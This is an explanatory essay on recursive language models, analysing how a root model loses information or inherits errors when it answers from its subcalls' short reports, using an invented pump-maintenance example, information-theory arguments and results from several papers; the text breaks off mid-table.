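# Information loss and compounding errors when a recursive language model relies on the answers of its subcalls

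## How a root model answers from the reports of its subcalls

A recursive language model (RLM) is a program that lets a language model answer questions about texts too long for it to read at once. The program keeps the text outside the model, as a variable in a programming session, and the model writes code that inspects the variable and starts further model calls on parts of it. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab introduced the method in *Recursive Language Models* (2025) and tested it on inputs of up to 11 million tokens (words or fragments of words). Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex have since adopted similar features.

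The root model receives the user's question and gives the final answer. Every other model call is a subcall. The model instance that makes a subcall is the parent, the instance that answers it is the child, and the text or value the child returns is its report. A report is usually far shorter than what the child read. When the root works from reports, its answer depends on what information the children include and whether that information is correct.

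### HCH: one person, little time, many copies

The arrangement resembles an older thought experiment from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Ought, a research organisation, studied how to split hard thinking into small, mostly independent tasks. *Factored Cognition*, its project page, starts with a person who has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question. She can look up facts and do calculations, but she can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. She can do a good deal more with 100 assistants, each a copy of herself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. The next step is to give every assistant 100 assistants too, and so on.

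HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", continues this without end. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it through a man called Hugh, who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult another copy. One commenter pointed out that if every Hugh passed his question on unchanged, nobody would do any work. The tree gives an answer when each Hugh answers the questions he can and splits the others into smaller ones.

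The definition sets no time limit, so another commenter, Rafael Harth, treated HCH as a family of schemes, one for each choice of person and thinking time. A third asked what a tree could do with one day per person, ten questions each and ten levels, which comes to about 1.1 billion people. Christiano guessed that it could get roughly from knowing no calculus to understanding general relativity, at least if people could also pass along pointers (references with which the receiver can open a text), and added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is not enough even to become fluent in calculus. They disagree about whether an understanding that takes one person years can exist spread across people who each have a day.

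The time limit is also why each person in the tree sees only short answers. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* works through the multiplication 351 × 5019. The worker at the top has a page showing her question, the subquestions she has asked, and their answers. For the subquestion 300 × 5019, she receives 1,505,700 without the working and adds it to the other partial results. If the answer came with fifty pages of reasoning, she could not read them in time. With 100 assistants, she has nine seconds per answer even if she does nothing but read.

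The width of the channel is a design choice. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes a high-bandwidth version, in which each person has between 15 minutes and a day and can read whatever fits in that time, from a low-bandwidth version, in which a person may only see inputs from a small fixed set. Christiano roughly estimates that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. In ordinary English, these sizes correspond to messages of about 10 and 38 words. The tight limit is meant to keep harmful text from reaching a person and corrupting her. RLMs are at the high-bandwidth end because their subcalls read long stretches of raw text.

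### The context window in place of the clock

A language model's context window is the number of tokens it can attend to at once, counting both its input and what it has written. GPT-5, the main model in the first RLM experiments, had a window of 272,000 tokens. The practical limit can be much lower because models do worse as their input grows, an effect known as context rot. On one test with inputs of 32,000 tokens, GPT-5 on its own scored 0.1 out of 100. This is a good reason to keep each chunk (the piece of the input given to one subcall) far smaller than the window.

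Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, reduce recursion to two operations. A "call" pauses the parent and opens a fresh context that contains only the subquestion. A "return" deletes the child's context and appends only its answer to the parent's context. The total length of all the paused and active contexts can therefore be huge, because only the longest single context has to fit in the window. Yang and colleagues prove that recursion can solve any problem solvable in 2^O(S(n)) steps, a number exponential in S(n), where n is the length of the input and S(n) is the longest context allowed, which must be at least n. A model that wrote everything in one growing context would need an exponentially longer context.

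The theorem describes what suitable models can compute when every call does its part correctly, so it gives no guarantee when calls make mistakes. Yang and colleagues also note that recursion does not shorten the text that a call has to read. If an answer depends on a sentence deep in a long document, some call must have that sentence in its context. If it depends on two sentences in different chunks, their content has to be combined somewhere, and an RLM will often have only two subcall reports to combine.

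### The algorithm

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab set out the RLM as a short loop. In words, it runs as follows.

1. The program opens a REPL (read-eval-print loop), a programming session that runs each piece of code as it arrives and keeps the variables in between. It stores the whole input there as one string variable.
2. It adds a function to the session that makes a subcall. Code hands the function a prompt and gets a report back.
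3. It gives the root model a description of the input: the length, a short prefix, and how to get at the rest. This description stays the same size however long the input is.
4. The root writes code.
5. The session runs the code, which can search the input, cut it into chunks, make subcalls inside a loop and save the reports in new variables.
6. The program adds to the root's context the code and the beginning of whatever the code printed, along with the length of the full printout. The remainder of the printout never enters the root's context.
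7. If the code has set a variable called Final, the program returns its value as the answer. If not, the loop goes back to step 4.

Truncating the printout in step 6 keeps the root's context small. If each turn adds c tokens and the window holds K, the root gets at most K/c turns. A window of 272,000 tokens allows 136 turns of 2,000 tokens, and each turn can launch any number of subcalls.

The loop in step 5 matters just as much. Zhang and colleagues contrast their algorithm with a similar-looking design that puts the input straight into the model's context and has the model write out each subcall as a separate request, which limits it to delegating a few tasks. With a loop, the model can send a thousand chunks to a thousand subcalls in three lines of code, and it may never print the thousand reports that come back.

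The recursion depth is the number of levels of subcalls allowed below the root. At depth 0, the root has only its code and can't make subcalls. At depth 1, its children are the leaves of the tree, ordinary model calls that can't delegate further. At greater depths, a child can be an RLM itself, with its own session and children. Zhang and colleagues tried depths from 0 to 3 and used 1 as the default, so the usual RLM resembles a very shallow version of HCH. In their GPT-5 experiments, the children were instances of GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, so the root relied on answers from a model weaker than itself.

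The root's system prompt, or standing instructions, suggests that it split the input into chunks, ask a child about each one, save the answers, and give them all to a final call that merges them into the result. Code can do this merge instead of a model, for example by adding up numbers.

Roots differ in how much they delegate. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, ran the open model Qwen3.8-27B as an RLM on eight long-text benchmarks and found that it made at least one subcall in only 43% of its runs. After they trained it for this role, it did so in 97% of runs, with about 98 subcalls per run. The trained model's subcalls processed about 276,000 tokens per run and its root 44,000, so most of the reading happened outside the root's context.

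### What reaches the root, and how much of it

The root can learn about the input in three ways.

- A computation in code. The root can count lines, search for a word or sort entries by date. The result is exact, because the code goes through every character it is pointed at.
- A printed snippet. The root can print part of the input and read it. The wording is exact, but the program cuts off long printouts, so the view is partial.
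- A child's report. A child can read a whole chunk for its meaning and answer in a line. This is lossy, because the report replaces the text, and the report may also be wrong.

When a printout is cut off, the root model receives its full length along with the beginning, so it can work out how much is missing. A subcall's report doesn't show how much the subcall overlooked. A subcall that missed an important paragraph can return the same "No faults found" as one that missed nothing.

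A root model can use code to compute an exact answer to the wrong question. In one run that Zhang and colleagues describe, the task was to compare how often two categories occurred among 3,182 questions, and the instructions forbade estimating. The root's final code went through only about the first 1,000 questions, though its answer happened to be right.

Code can also process reports, but it doesn't correct the errors in them. In another run the root, the open model Qwen3-Coder, had to list all pairs of users whose questions met a certain condition. It had subcalls label the questions in batches of 100, then used code to select 131 users and form every pair. If a subcall's error had wrongly put one user on that list, the code would have produced 130 wrong pairs. The run failed for a different reason. The model had the finished list in a variable, but it repeated the work several times and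 finally typed out a new, wrong answer instead of returning the variable.

A run with GPT-5 as root used all three routes. The question asked who had won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a vegetable stew, and the input was 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens. The root first ran code that searched for a handful of words and printed up to five passages for each. Some of the words came from the question, and others, such as the name of a Philippine stew, were the model's guesses. One passage looked promising, so the root made a subcall on it, and the child returned a name. The root then sent the article to another child and asked for the year, the pageant, the winner, and whether it was the thirteenth festival. A last child shortened the winner's name to first and last. This child received only the line that the previous child had returned, not the article, so it could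 not have caught a mistake in that line. The final answer was correct, and the run cost about eight cents.

The second look at the article was possible because the input stays in its variable until the run ends. When their context fills up, many other agents use compaction, which means they summarise what they have so far, discard the original and continue from the summary. Zhang and colleagues object that this presumes some early details can safely be forgotten. If a dropped detail turns out to matter later, a compacting agent can't recover it from the summary, whereas an RLM's root can go back to the same chunk with a better question.

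Going back to the source text takes another subcall, and something has to prompt the root to make one. The root can run a new query on the text, but it can't check why the first child answered as it did, because that child's reasoning is gone.

### The test tasks

Much of the evidence on RLMs comes from five tasks, which Zhang and colleagues chose because their difficulty grows with input length in different ways.

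| Task | What the model has to do | Input length (tokens) | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH | Find one phrase or number in a mass of unrelated text | 8,000 to 1 million | One fact |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Answer a question by piecing together several of 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | A few facts in different documents |
| OOLONG | Sort general-knowledge questions, one per line, into six categories by meaning, then answer a question about the totals | 131,000 | Nearly every line |
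| OOLONG-Pairs | List all pairs of users whose questions meet a condition | 32,000 | Nearly every pair of lines |
| CodeQA | Pick the correct statement about a code repository | 23,000 to 4.2 million | A fixed number of files |

S-NIAH is short for "single needle in a haystack". OOLONG-Pairs is scored by F1, which combines the share of listed pairs that are correct with the share of correct pairs that the model listed. The others are scored by the number of correct answers.

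Tasks differ widely in how much the root needs reports from its subcalls. In S-NIAH, a keyword search may find the needle without any subcalls. In OOLONG, no keyword identifies a question as being about an abstract concept, for example, and when Zhang and colleagues removed subcalls, the root resorted to crude keyword rules. With subcalls, the root has to rely on their labels for hundreds or thousands of lines. In OOLONG-Pairs, those labels are then combined in pairs, and a thousand lines make about half a million pairs.

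### An invented example: the pump

None of these tasks is much like the work for which somebody would want a dependable answer, so an invented case will help. A plant has a pump that has been out of service. Its file holds 100 maintenance reports of about 1,000 words each, and the engineer on duty asks an RLM whether the pump is safe to restart. (The documents in the file are always "maintenance reports"; "report" alone still means what a child returns.)

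The root writes a loop with one subcall for each of 100 maintenance reports. Each subcall reads one report and answers in about 20 words whether anything in it bears on restarting the pump. The root prints the 100 answers, reads them and gives its verdict, having read about 2,000 words instead of 100,000.

Suppose maintenance report 17 records that a pump's relief valve, which lets off excess pressure, was reset to open at 9 bar, and report 62 records that the pump was fitted with a new shaft seal rated for 7 bar. The subcalls return "Relief valve reset and working" and "Shaft seal replaced, no leaks". Both summaries are true, but they leave out the pressures. The root therefore answers that the pump is safe, although the pressure can now exceed the seal's rating before the valve opens.

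This is an omission, meaning that a report contains nothing false but lacks a detail needed for the final answer. Neither child made an obvious mistake, since neither figure is alarming without the other. Ought describes the same worry about trees of human workers, where each worker may act sensibly on what she sees, yet a failure can go unnoticed because nobody sees the whole. The problem gets worse when a child doesn't have the user's question. In one of the worked examples in the RLM system prompt, the code asks for a summary of each section without passing the question on, so the child can't tell which figures to keep.

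A child's report is false if it contains a claim the source text does not support. For example, a technician might write in maintenance report 85 that he postponed the pressure test because he had no gauge, and the child might return "Pressure test passed". False reports can come from misreading, but also from answering without searching the input. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) includes runs in which subcalls supplied physical constants from the model's memory instead.

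Someone who compared the report on the pressure test with maintenance report 85, claim by claim, would find the error. The same kind of comparison would not reveal the other failure, because the documents support every claim in the reports on the valve and the seal.

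## What a correct but short report leaves out

In the pump example, two children each left a pressure out of a true report. A child can just as easily leave out a remark with no figure in it. Suppose maintenance report 31 records that the pump's inlet seal, from batch K4, passed on its second test. Report 77 covers a different pump and records that seals from batch K4 fail after retesting. The root asks each child whether its document shows a problem with the pump that the engineer wants to restart. Both children correctly answer "No problem found", because a passed test isn't a problem and report 77 doesn't mention this pump's seal. An engineer who read both reports would see that the seal could fail and would leave the pump switched off.

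Suppose that, before anyone opens the file, there is a 50% chance that the seal needed a second test and an independent 50% chance that its batch has the flaw. The pump is dangerous only if both are true, so the probability of danger is 25%. The children would return "No problem found" in all four possible cases, so after reading both reports the root should still put the danger at 25%, while someone with the two documents would know for certain whether the pump is dangerous.

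### What the root can't recover

Information theory has a measure for this loss. The entropy H(Y) of an unknown answer Y is the uncertainty about it, counted in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit. H(Y|M) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after somebody reads a message M. The mutual information between the answer and the message is the difference:

I(Y;M) = H(Y) − H(Y|M)

Let Y be whether the pump is dangerous. The probability that it is dangerous is one in four, so the uncertainty about Y, H(Y), is about 0.81 bits. Reading the two documents, X, removes all of this uncertainty, so I(Y;X) is also about 0.81 bits, while reading the two reports, M, removes none of it, so I(Y;M) is zero.

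The reports depend on the correct answer only through the input, because the children read X and nobody tells them Y. Whenever this holds, the data-processing inequality applies:

I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;X)

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, use it to compare one model that reads the full context with several models that pass messages. They derive that the lowest error rate achievable from the messages is at least as high as the lowest achievable from the full context. This is because someone with the full context can write the messages herself, by the same procedure, and then apply the same rule as a reader of the messages. She will be right exactly as often as that reader, so the best rule for the full context can't do worse than the best rule for the messages.

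The same step applies again when the root merges the reports into a final answer A, so I(Y;A) ≤ I(Y;M). A larger root model or more thinking time can't raise this limit, because the root still has only M to work from. The root may still guess well from what it learned in training. If it learned there that batch K4 is bad, it will treat the pump as suspect, but that information didn't come from the reports.

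The inequality doesn't show that one model should read the whole file by itself. It compares the information available to two readers, and a model may use only part of what is in its context. Tran and Kiela treat such a model as if it were reading a degraded copy of the text. The children didn't write their reports from that degraded copy, so the inequality doesn't apply between it and the reports, and the reports may contain more information. According to *PACE* (2026), a comparison of multi-agent designs, the argument favours the single model when both sides get the same total number of reasoning tokens and the single model doesn't get worse as its context grows.

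Tran and Kiela's tests meet both conditions that favor the single model. On multi-step world-knowledge questions with equal thinking budgets, the single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget above 100 tokens. RLMs are meant for inputs of up to millions of tokens, where the second condition fails badly.

### Enough for one question, too little for another

A report M is sufficient for a question with answer Y when also reading the input X would add no information about Y, so H(Y|M) = H(Y|X). The same report can be sufficient for one question and insufficient for another. For example, "The inlet seal passed its test" is enough to tell whether anyone tested the seal, but not whether they tested it twice.

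*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent sees which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another sees which one the supplier delivered. If the two types are equally likely and independent, each agent's correct estimate of the chance of a match is 50%, whichever connector it saw. Two reports of 50% give the root no information about whether the connectors match, but their names would be enough to determine it. Chu and Shen define the reporting loss as the uncertainty that remains after perfectly accurate reports, minus the uncertainty that remains after all the evidence. Here the loss is one bit, which is all of the initial uncertainty about whether the connectors match.

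Probabilities work well when the pieces of evidence are independent signs of the same thing. Suppose a machine is as likely to be faulty as not, and three sensors watch it, each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors. If all three indicate a fault, each child reports 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. The root can multiply the odds to get 93%, the same figure it would get from the raw readings. Chu and Shen tested this case with two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5, and the combined reports gave the exact probability for all 32 patterns of readings. If the children also share some evidence, the root has to divide out the repeated copies.

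Agents then matched orders to products by connector, capacity and temperature rating. A formula that combined the agents' probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, while a model that read the specifications got all 60. The Qwen models' probabilities were exactly correct, so no child had made a mistake. If a product is compatible whenever its connector matches and its ratings are at least as high as the order requires, only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible, so always answering "incompatible" would do about as well as the formula.

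In a further test, Chu and Shen varied the theoretical reporting loss over nine settings and compared it with the extra error they measured. For the larger Qwen model, the two never differed by more than 0.020 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They also cite HiddenBench, a benchmark that divides the facts needed for a decision among a group of agents. Across 15 models, the groups reached 30.1% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts.

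In principle, the root could have detected the danger if the children had reported percentages. Given the odds, one child would report a 50% chance of danger on finding a second test, and the other would report the same on finding the flaw in the batch. The pump is dangerous if both facts hold and safe otherwise, so two reports of 50% would together mean certain danger, though a root that averaged them would miss it. But the first child would need the information that a second test can matter, which it can't get from maintenance report 31.

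Sometimes a root can work out in advance what a sufficient report has to contain. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the task of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Say one chunk holds 3, 5 and 40 and another holds 12, 18 and 20. The answer is 5. If each child gets the original question and returns the second-smallest number in its chunk, the root gets 5 and 18 and can't tell which numbers lie below them. If each returns its smallest, the root gets 3 and 12, and neither is the answer. Each child has to return its two smallest numbers, because the second-smallest number overall has only one number below it and so must be among the two smallest in its chunk. In the paper's system, a separate planner model rewrites the user's question into instructions for the children, and it changed the request to the two smallest numbers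 by itself.

The same method works for the tenth-smallest number if each child returns its ten smallest numbers, but it fails for the median. If a list is split in half, any number in the first half could be the median of the whole list, depending on what the second half contains. A child that can answer only once therefore has to return its entire half.

### Weak and strong links between chunks

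Xu and colleagues split a system's score into factors to separate this kind of loss from ordinary mistakes. Let S be the score, y* the correct answer, a* the best reports that the chosen format allows, and â the reports that the children really return. Let h be the merge in use and h* the best possible merge. Then

S(h(â)) / S(y*) = [S(h*(a*)) / S(y*)] × [S(h(a*)) / S(h*(a*))] × [S(h(â)) / S(h(a*))]

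The first factor, the task term, is below 1 when even perfect reports and a perfect merge would lose points. The second, the aggregation term, measures the loss from using the actual merge on perfect reports. The third, the model term, measures the further loss from the children's own errors. In an invented example, a perfect merge of perfect reports would score 80 out of 100, while the actual merge would score 72 on perfect reports and 54 on the actual ones. The factors are then 0.80, 0.90 (72/80) and 0.75 (54/72), and their product is 0.54.

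The equation always holds because the intermediate scores cancel, and it shows where an improvement could help. In the pump example, the loss is entirely in the task term, since the child calls answered perfectly in a format that had no room for the second test. Better child calls or a better merge would not change that loss.

Xu and colleagues distinguish three regimes.

- All the losses are negligible, as when one chunk contains the whole answer and the models find it reliably.
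- The task term dominates. They call this the "silo effect": splitting the text destroys links that the answer depends on, and better models don't help.
- The model term dominates, because a model gets confused by very long inputs. They call this "brain fog", and here splitting pays off.

They also prove that, beyond some input length, splitting the input gives a smaller loss than using a single model, on two assumptions. The single model's loss, measured as the negative logarithm of its score, must grow faster than linearly with input length, and the loss per chunk must stay below a fixed amount. The result is weaker than it sounds, because the split system's loss can still grow linearly with length, which means its score shrinks exponentially. The second assumption also excludes tasks for which no short report suffices.

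The experiments used inputs of 128,000 tokens and varied the chunk size. The scores of the open model Llama-3.1-70B depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Links between chunks | 1,000-token chunks | 16,000-token chunks | 64,000-token chunks | Whole input in one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a given key | None | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.15 |
| Find the k-th largest or smallest number | Few, and known in advance | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
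| Answer open questions about a text | Some | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Name a masked character in a script | Many | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

In the first task, the child that has the right chunk can return the value and the others can return nothing, so short reports lose no information. Splitting the number task even let the weaker model outscore the stronger GPT-4o, which scored 0.33 when it read all 128,000 tokens at once. But in the character task, the model has to infer a masked speaker's name from how people talk to and about each other across many scenes, and Llama did worse as the chunks got smaller.

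That last row is weaker evidence for the silo effect than Xu and colleagues suggest. Llama named the character only 18% of the time even when it had the whole script, so reports don't explain most of its failures. GPT-4o-mini's score barely changed with chunk size, ranging from 0.12 to 0.18 when the script was split into chunks and reaching 0.19 on the whole script.

Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens made no difference to the character task and lowered the score for open questions from 0.63 to 0.54 at the middle chunk size. This is unsurprising, because an overlap only preserves links between passages near a chunk boundary, and maintenance reports 31 and 77 would be as far apart as before.

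Xu and colleagues also compared the planner's instructions with plain ones that gave each child the original task. The planner's instructions did visibly better on the number task and on multiple-choice questions, and they count this improvement as a smaller aggregation loss. By their own definitions, some of it belongs to the task term, because asking each child for two numbers instead of one changes what the reports can contain, and no merge could have recovered the missing number.

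### Reports written before the question

A child told to list every test and its result would have returned the second test. But the root writes its instructions before it has read the file, so it has to guess which details will matter. The index problem is a simple model of this situation from communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something. Alice holds a string of n bits. Bob holds a number i between 1 and n and wants to know the i-th bit. Alice sends Bob a single message without knowing i. Alice is the child, her string is the chunk, and i is the detail that later turns out to matter.

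If Bob must always be right, Alice's message has to be n bits long. There are 2ⁿ possible strings but only 2ⁿ − 1 messages shorter than n bits, so if Alice used only shorter messages, two different strings would have to share one. If Bob's number points to a position where those strings differ, he gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one.

Letting Bob make mistakes doesn't help much. Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), include the theorem that the message must still grow in proportion to n. The theorem holds even if Bob only has to be right two times in three, which is the requirement in *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025), a paper that uses the problem to prove limits on compressing a language model's working memory. If the bits are random, a message that lets Bob guess a bit correctly with probability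 p must share at least 1 − H(p) bits of mutual information with it, where H(p) is the entropy of an event with probability p, and these amounts add up over the string. The message therefore needs at least 8% of the string's length if Bob is right two times in three, and at least 92% if he is right 99% of the time.

A summary of a maintenance report can do far better than the theorem's result for random bits, because much of the report's wording is predictable and a root can predict many of the likely questions. But pressures, dates and batch numbers are much harder to predict from the surrounding text, and the pump cases depended on such details.

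The main obstacle for the child was selecting what to include, not the length of the report. According to *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of ways for models to exchange internal states instead of text, one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits. A 20-word report, at about 27 tokens, could therefore carry more than 400 bits, which leaves plenty of room for "Inlet seal, batch K4, passed on second test".

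If Bob may speak first, he can send i, which takes about log₂ n bits, and Alice can reply with one bit. For a chunk with 64 yes-or-no facts, this takes seven bits instead of 64.

Chu and Shen tested how well language models share information when the sender doesn't know which part is needed. One agent had a maintenance manual that listed, for each of 16 or 64 error codes, whether the machine needed service. Another had the error code. With 64 tokens for messages, the reader got 74 of 100 cases right when the first agent had to send entries without knowing the code, and all 100 when the second agent sent the code first. When everyone knew the code from the start, the reader got all 100 right with either method.

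The advantage of asking first depends on how compactly a message can encode the facts. When a program wrote the whole table in a compact code, the table fit into the 64 tokens, and asking first no longer made a difference. Even a message that contains all the necessary facts can be hard to use. With a table of 1,024 entries and a larger message budget, the reader received everything it needed but still got 3 of 25 cases wrong, until Chu and Shen gave it eight times as many tokens to think with.

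An RLM's root can do what Bob does, because the input stays in its variable and the root can make a second subcall with a more specific question. But Bob knows his number, whereas the root in the pump example has no information that a second test matters. That information is in maintenance report 77, and the child that processed the report returned "No problem found". After two such answers, the root has no more reason to make another subcall than if the pump were safe.

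To catch dangers that involve two documents, the root model could run a subcall on every pair. A file of 100 maintenance reports has 4,950 pairs. If each report is 1,000 words long, the subcalls would read almost 10 million words, about 100 times the length of the file. Dangers that involve three documents would require checking 161,700 combinations. OOLONG-Pairs doesn't require subcalls on every pair because the question states the condition a pair must meet. The subcalls only have to label single lines, and code can then find the matching pairs.

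Models that have the question can also fail to include it in their messages. In Chu and Shen's tests, the small model Gemma 4 left the error code out of its message in 32 of 50 cases. Requesting information first then gave 35 correct answers, compared with 37 for sending entries without a request.

### What the child isn't told

Information also gets lost when the root calls a child. A child usually sees only the prompt that the root's code has put together, so its choice of what to report can't depend on anything missing from that prompt. Including the user's question helps, but even if the prompt for maintenance report 31 says that the engineer wants to restart the pump, the child can still omit a second test as insignificant unless the prompt also mentions batch K4.

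Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem on LongCoT-mini, a set of long reasoning problems whose parts depend on each other. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of them, and as an RLM it solved 50.6%. They then added hints for the root, including instructions to copy each subquestion word for word and to put every earlier result the subquestion uses into the prompt, since the child has no access to the whole problem or the saved answers. The score rose to 65.6%. On the mathematics problems, the plain model solved 26.0%, while the RLM solved 5.6% without the hints and 32.0% with them. The hints also included instructions to check every answer and to leave all the reasoning to subcalls, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from more complete prompts.

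More context in the prompt also has a drawback. A child with a precise question will leave out whatever doesn't bear on it, and the root may later need the same reports for something else. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, found a mild form of this problem with web pages. For creative tasks, such as turning a page into a poem, summaries that models wrote without seeing the task tended to work better than summaries written for it.

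### How much summaries lose in practice

That comparison was a small part of what He and colleagues did. They studied systems in which one model, the compressor, summarises a text and a second model, the predictor, answers from the summary alone. The two correspond to a child and the root. They wanted to measure the quality of a summary without reference to any particular task, and chose the mutual information between the text and its summary, given the question. To estimate it, they took N texts x₁ to x_N and had the compressor write M summaries of each, where z_ij is the j-th summary of text i. The estimate is the average, over all the summaries, of

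log p(z_ij | x_i) − log [ (1/N) Σ_l p(z_ij | x_l) ]

The first term measures how probable the summary is under a model given the text it summarizes, and the second measures how probable it is on average over all N texts. A summary scores high if it could only have come from its own text, and near zero if it is vague enough to suit any of them.

The estimate can't exceed log N, because the average in the second term includes the summary's own text and so is at least p(z_ij | x_i)/N. He and colleagues used 20 texts on their question-answering datasets, so the ceiling there is about 3 nats, or 4.3 bits. That is only enough to identify which of the 20 texts a summary belongs to. A summary that gave a patient's name and birthday could reach the ceiling without including any test results. The larger Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 compressors did reach it on one dataset. A high score therefore doesn't show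 that a summary is sufficient, though a low score can show that it is poor.

The experiments used five datasets: LongHealth (invented patient files of about 5,000 to 7,000 words), FinanceBench (company reports), QASPER (scientific papers), WildChat (conversations with a chatbot) and FineWeb (web pages). On LongHealth, replacing a Qwen-2.5 compressor of 1.5 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size) with one of 7 billion raised accuracy by 60%, while replacing a predictor of 70 billion parameters with one of 405 billion raised it by at most 12%. This fits the data-processing inequality, since a better predictor can't restore what the summary dropped. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the compressor started out very small and the predictor was already large, and He and colleagues found that the gains from a larger predictor fade somewhere between 8 and 70 billion parameters.

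Accuracy hardly changed when He and colleagues asked for summaries of three, six or nine sentences. The better compressors wrote shorter summaries, and those from the 7-billion-parameter model were 4.6 times shorter than those from the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Using summaries from compressors of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the system scored 4 percentage points higher on LongHealth than GPT-4o did when it read the full files. This fits Tran and Kiela's point about models that use only part of a long context.

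He and colleagues sorted the compressors' errors into three groups.

| Error | Share of errors | Example from the patient files |
|---|---|---|
| The summary contains a wrong answer | 36.3% | It dates a patient's first heart disease to October 1995. The file records a heart attack in 1989. |
| The summary contains no answer | 33.3% | The question is about a heart procedure in May 1995. The summary covers a hospital stay in 2020. |
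| The summary lacks necessary details | 30.4% | The question is where a cancer has spread. The summary mentions "multiple metastases" but not the lungs, liver, heart, muscles or bones. |

The first group consists of false reports, which have separate causes. The other two groups are omissions, and together they make up almost two thirds of the errors. These omissions happened under favourable conditions, since the compressor had the question and instructions to include all the important details, and the one text it was reading contained everything it needed. A child in an RLM often has only a fragment, so these figures don't include joint losses like those in the connector and pump examples.

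The models in this study, Llama-3, Qwen-2.5 and GPT-4o from 2024 and Gemma-3 from early 2025, are now old, and current models would probably overlook fewer procedures and dates. The first runs by He and colleagues with the newer Qwen-3 showed the same advantage for larger compressors. Chu and Shen's measurements from November 2026 are more telling, because information was still lost even though the subcalls were already perfect. Better models reduce the losses from careless reading, but not the losses from a format that leaves out a necessary fact.

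### Summaries compared with a text that stays open

Zhang and colleagues compared the RLM with an agent that uses compaction and so has to rely on its own summaries. The scores with GPT-5 were as follows.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Summarising agent | RLM without subcalls | RLM with one level of subcalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 70.5 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
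| OOLONG | 44.0 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

The largest gap, 0.1 against 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, probably arises because GPT-5 can't list thousands of pairs by reading and writing, while the RLM can generate them with code. Loss of detail in summaries is a less likely cause, because the inputs for this task fill only about an eighth of GPT-5's window, so the agent had little reason to summarise anything. GPT-5 alone also scored 0.1, at about the same cost per question. OOLONG's inputs fit into the window too.

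BrowseComp-Plus is the better test, because its inputs are far too long for the window and the agent had to summarise. The agent scored 70.5, against 91.3 for the recursive model. To save money, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, write the summaries and used GPT-5 only for the final answer. He and colleagues' results on compressor size would suggest that this lowered the agent's score. Zhang and colleagues tried GPT-5 as the summariser on 20 of the questions and found its performance comparable, but 20 questions are too few to rule out a difference of several points. With Qwen3-Coder and one level of subcalls, the gap was smaller, at 38.0 against 44.7.

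With GPT-5, subcalls account for little of the RLM's lead on this task, since it scored 88.0 without them and 92.0 with two or three levels. Most of its advantage over summaries seems to come from keeping the original text available, so the root can search it again once it has identified what to look for. Qwen3-Coder gained much more from subcalls, but only with two or three levels, where they accounted for most of its lead over the summarising agent. It scored 46.0 without subcalls, about the same with one level, 68.0 with two and 68.7 with three.

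## Confident wrong reports and whether the root notices them

The root of an RLM can go back to the source text at any time, but a clear answer from a child gives it no reason to. Suppose the engineer asks at what pressure the pump's relief valve opens. Only maintenance report 17 contains the figure, 9 bar. The root hasn't identified the right document, so its code sends the question to all 100 children, 99 of which have texts that don't contain the answer. Those 99 should reply "not found", and any figure they return is a false report.

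### How a child comes to answer anyway

A child whose chunk lacks the answer can give one from what the model learned in training. It may return "10 bar" because many valves of this kind open at about 10 bar, much as the subcalls in *Think, But Don't Overthink* supplied physical constants. For public facts, such answers are often right. In *Sufficient Context* (2024), models answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the text they had was not enough to settle the answer, and most of those correct answers probably came from memory. A plant's maintenance file is unlikely to be in any model's training data, so figures given from memory would mostly be wrong there.

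A child can also answer from a near match. Maintenance report 52 might record that a relief valve opens at 6 bar, but the valve is on a pump next to the one the root is asking about. If the root's prompt mentions only "the pump" and the report identifies its pump by equipment number, the child can't tell that they are different pumps, so it returns "6 bar". *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) treats many failures to decline as cases where the model answers a different question from the one the user asked. Here the child has instead correctly answered "At what pressure does the valve in this document open?"

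Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *CLADE*, measured how much a near match misleads a model. They wrote 856 multiple-choice questions about drugs, such as which disease lovastatin treats. Each question offered five diseases and a sixth option, "Not enough information to tell". The models read a page about the drug that contained either the exact disease (familial hyperlipidemia), only the broader family (hyperlipidemia), or neither. The main comparison used the questions whose wrong diseases were all closely related to the right one.

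| Model | Declined when the page had neither name | Declined when the page had only the family | Share of answers correct, family only | Share of answers correct, exact disease |
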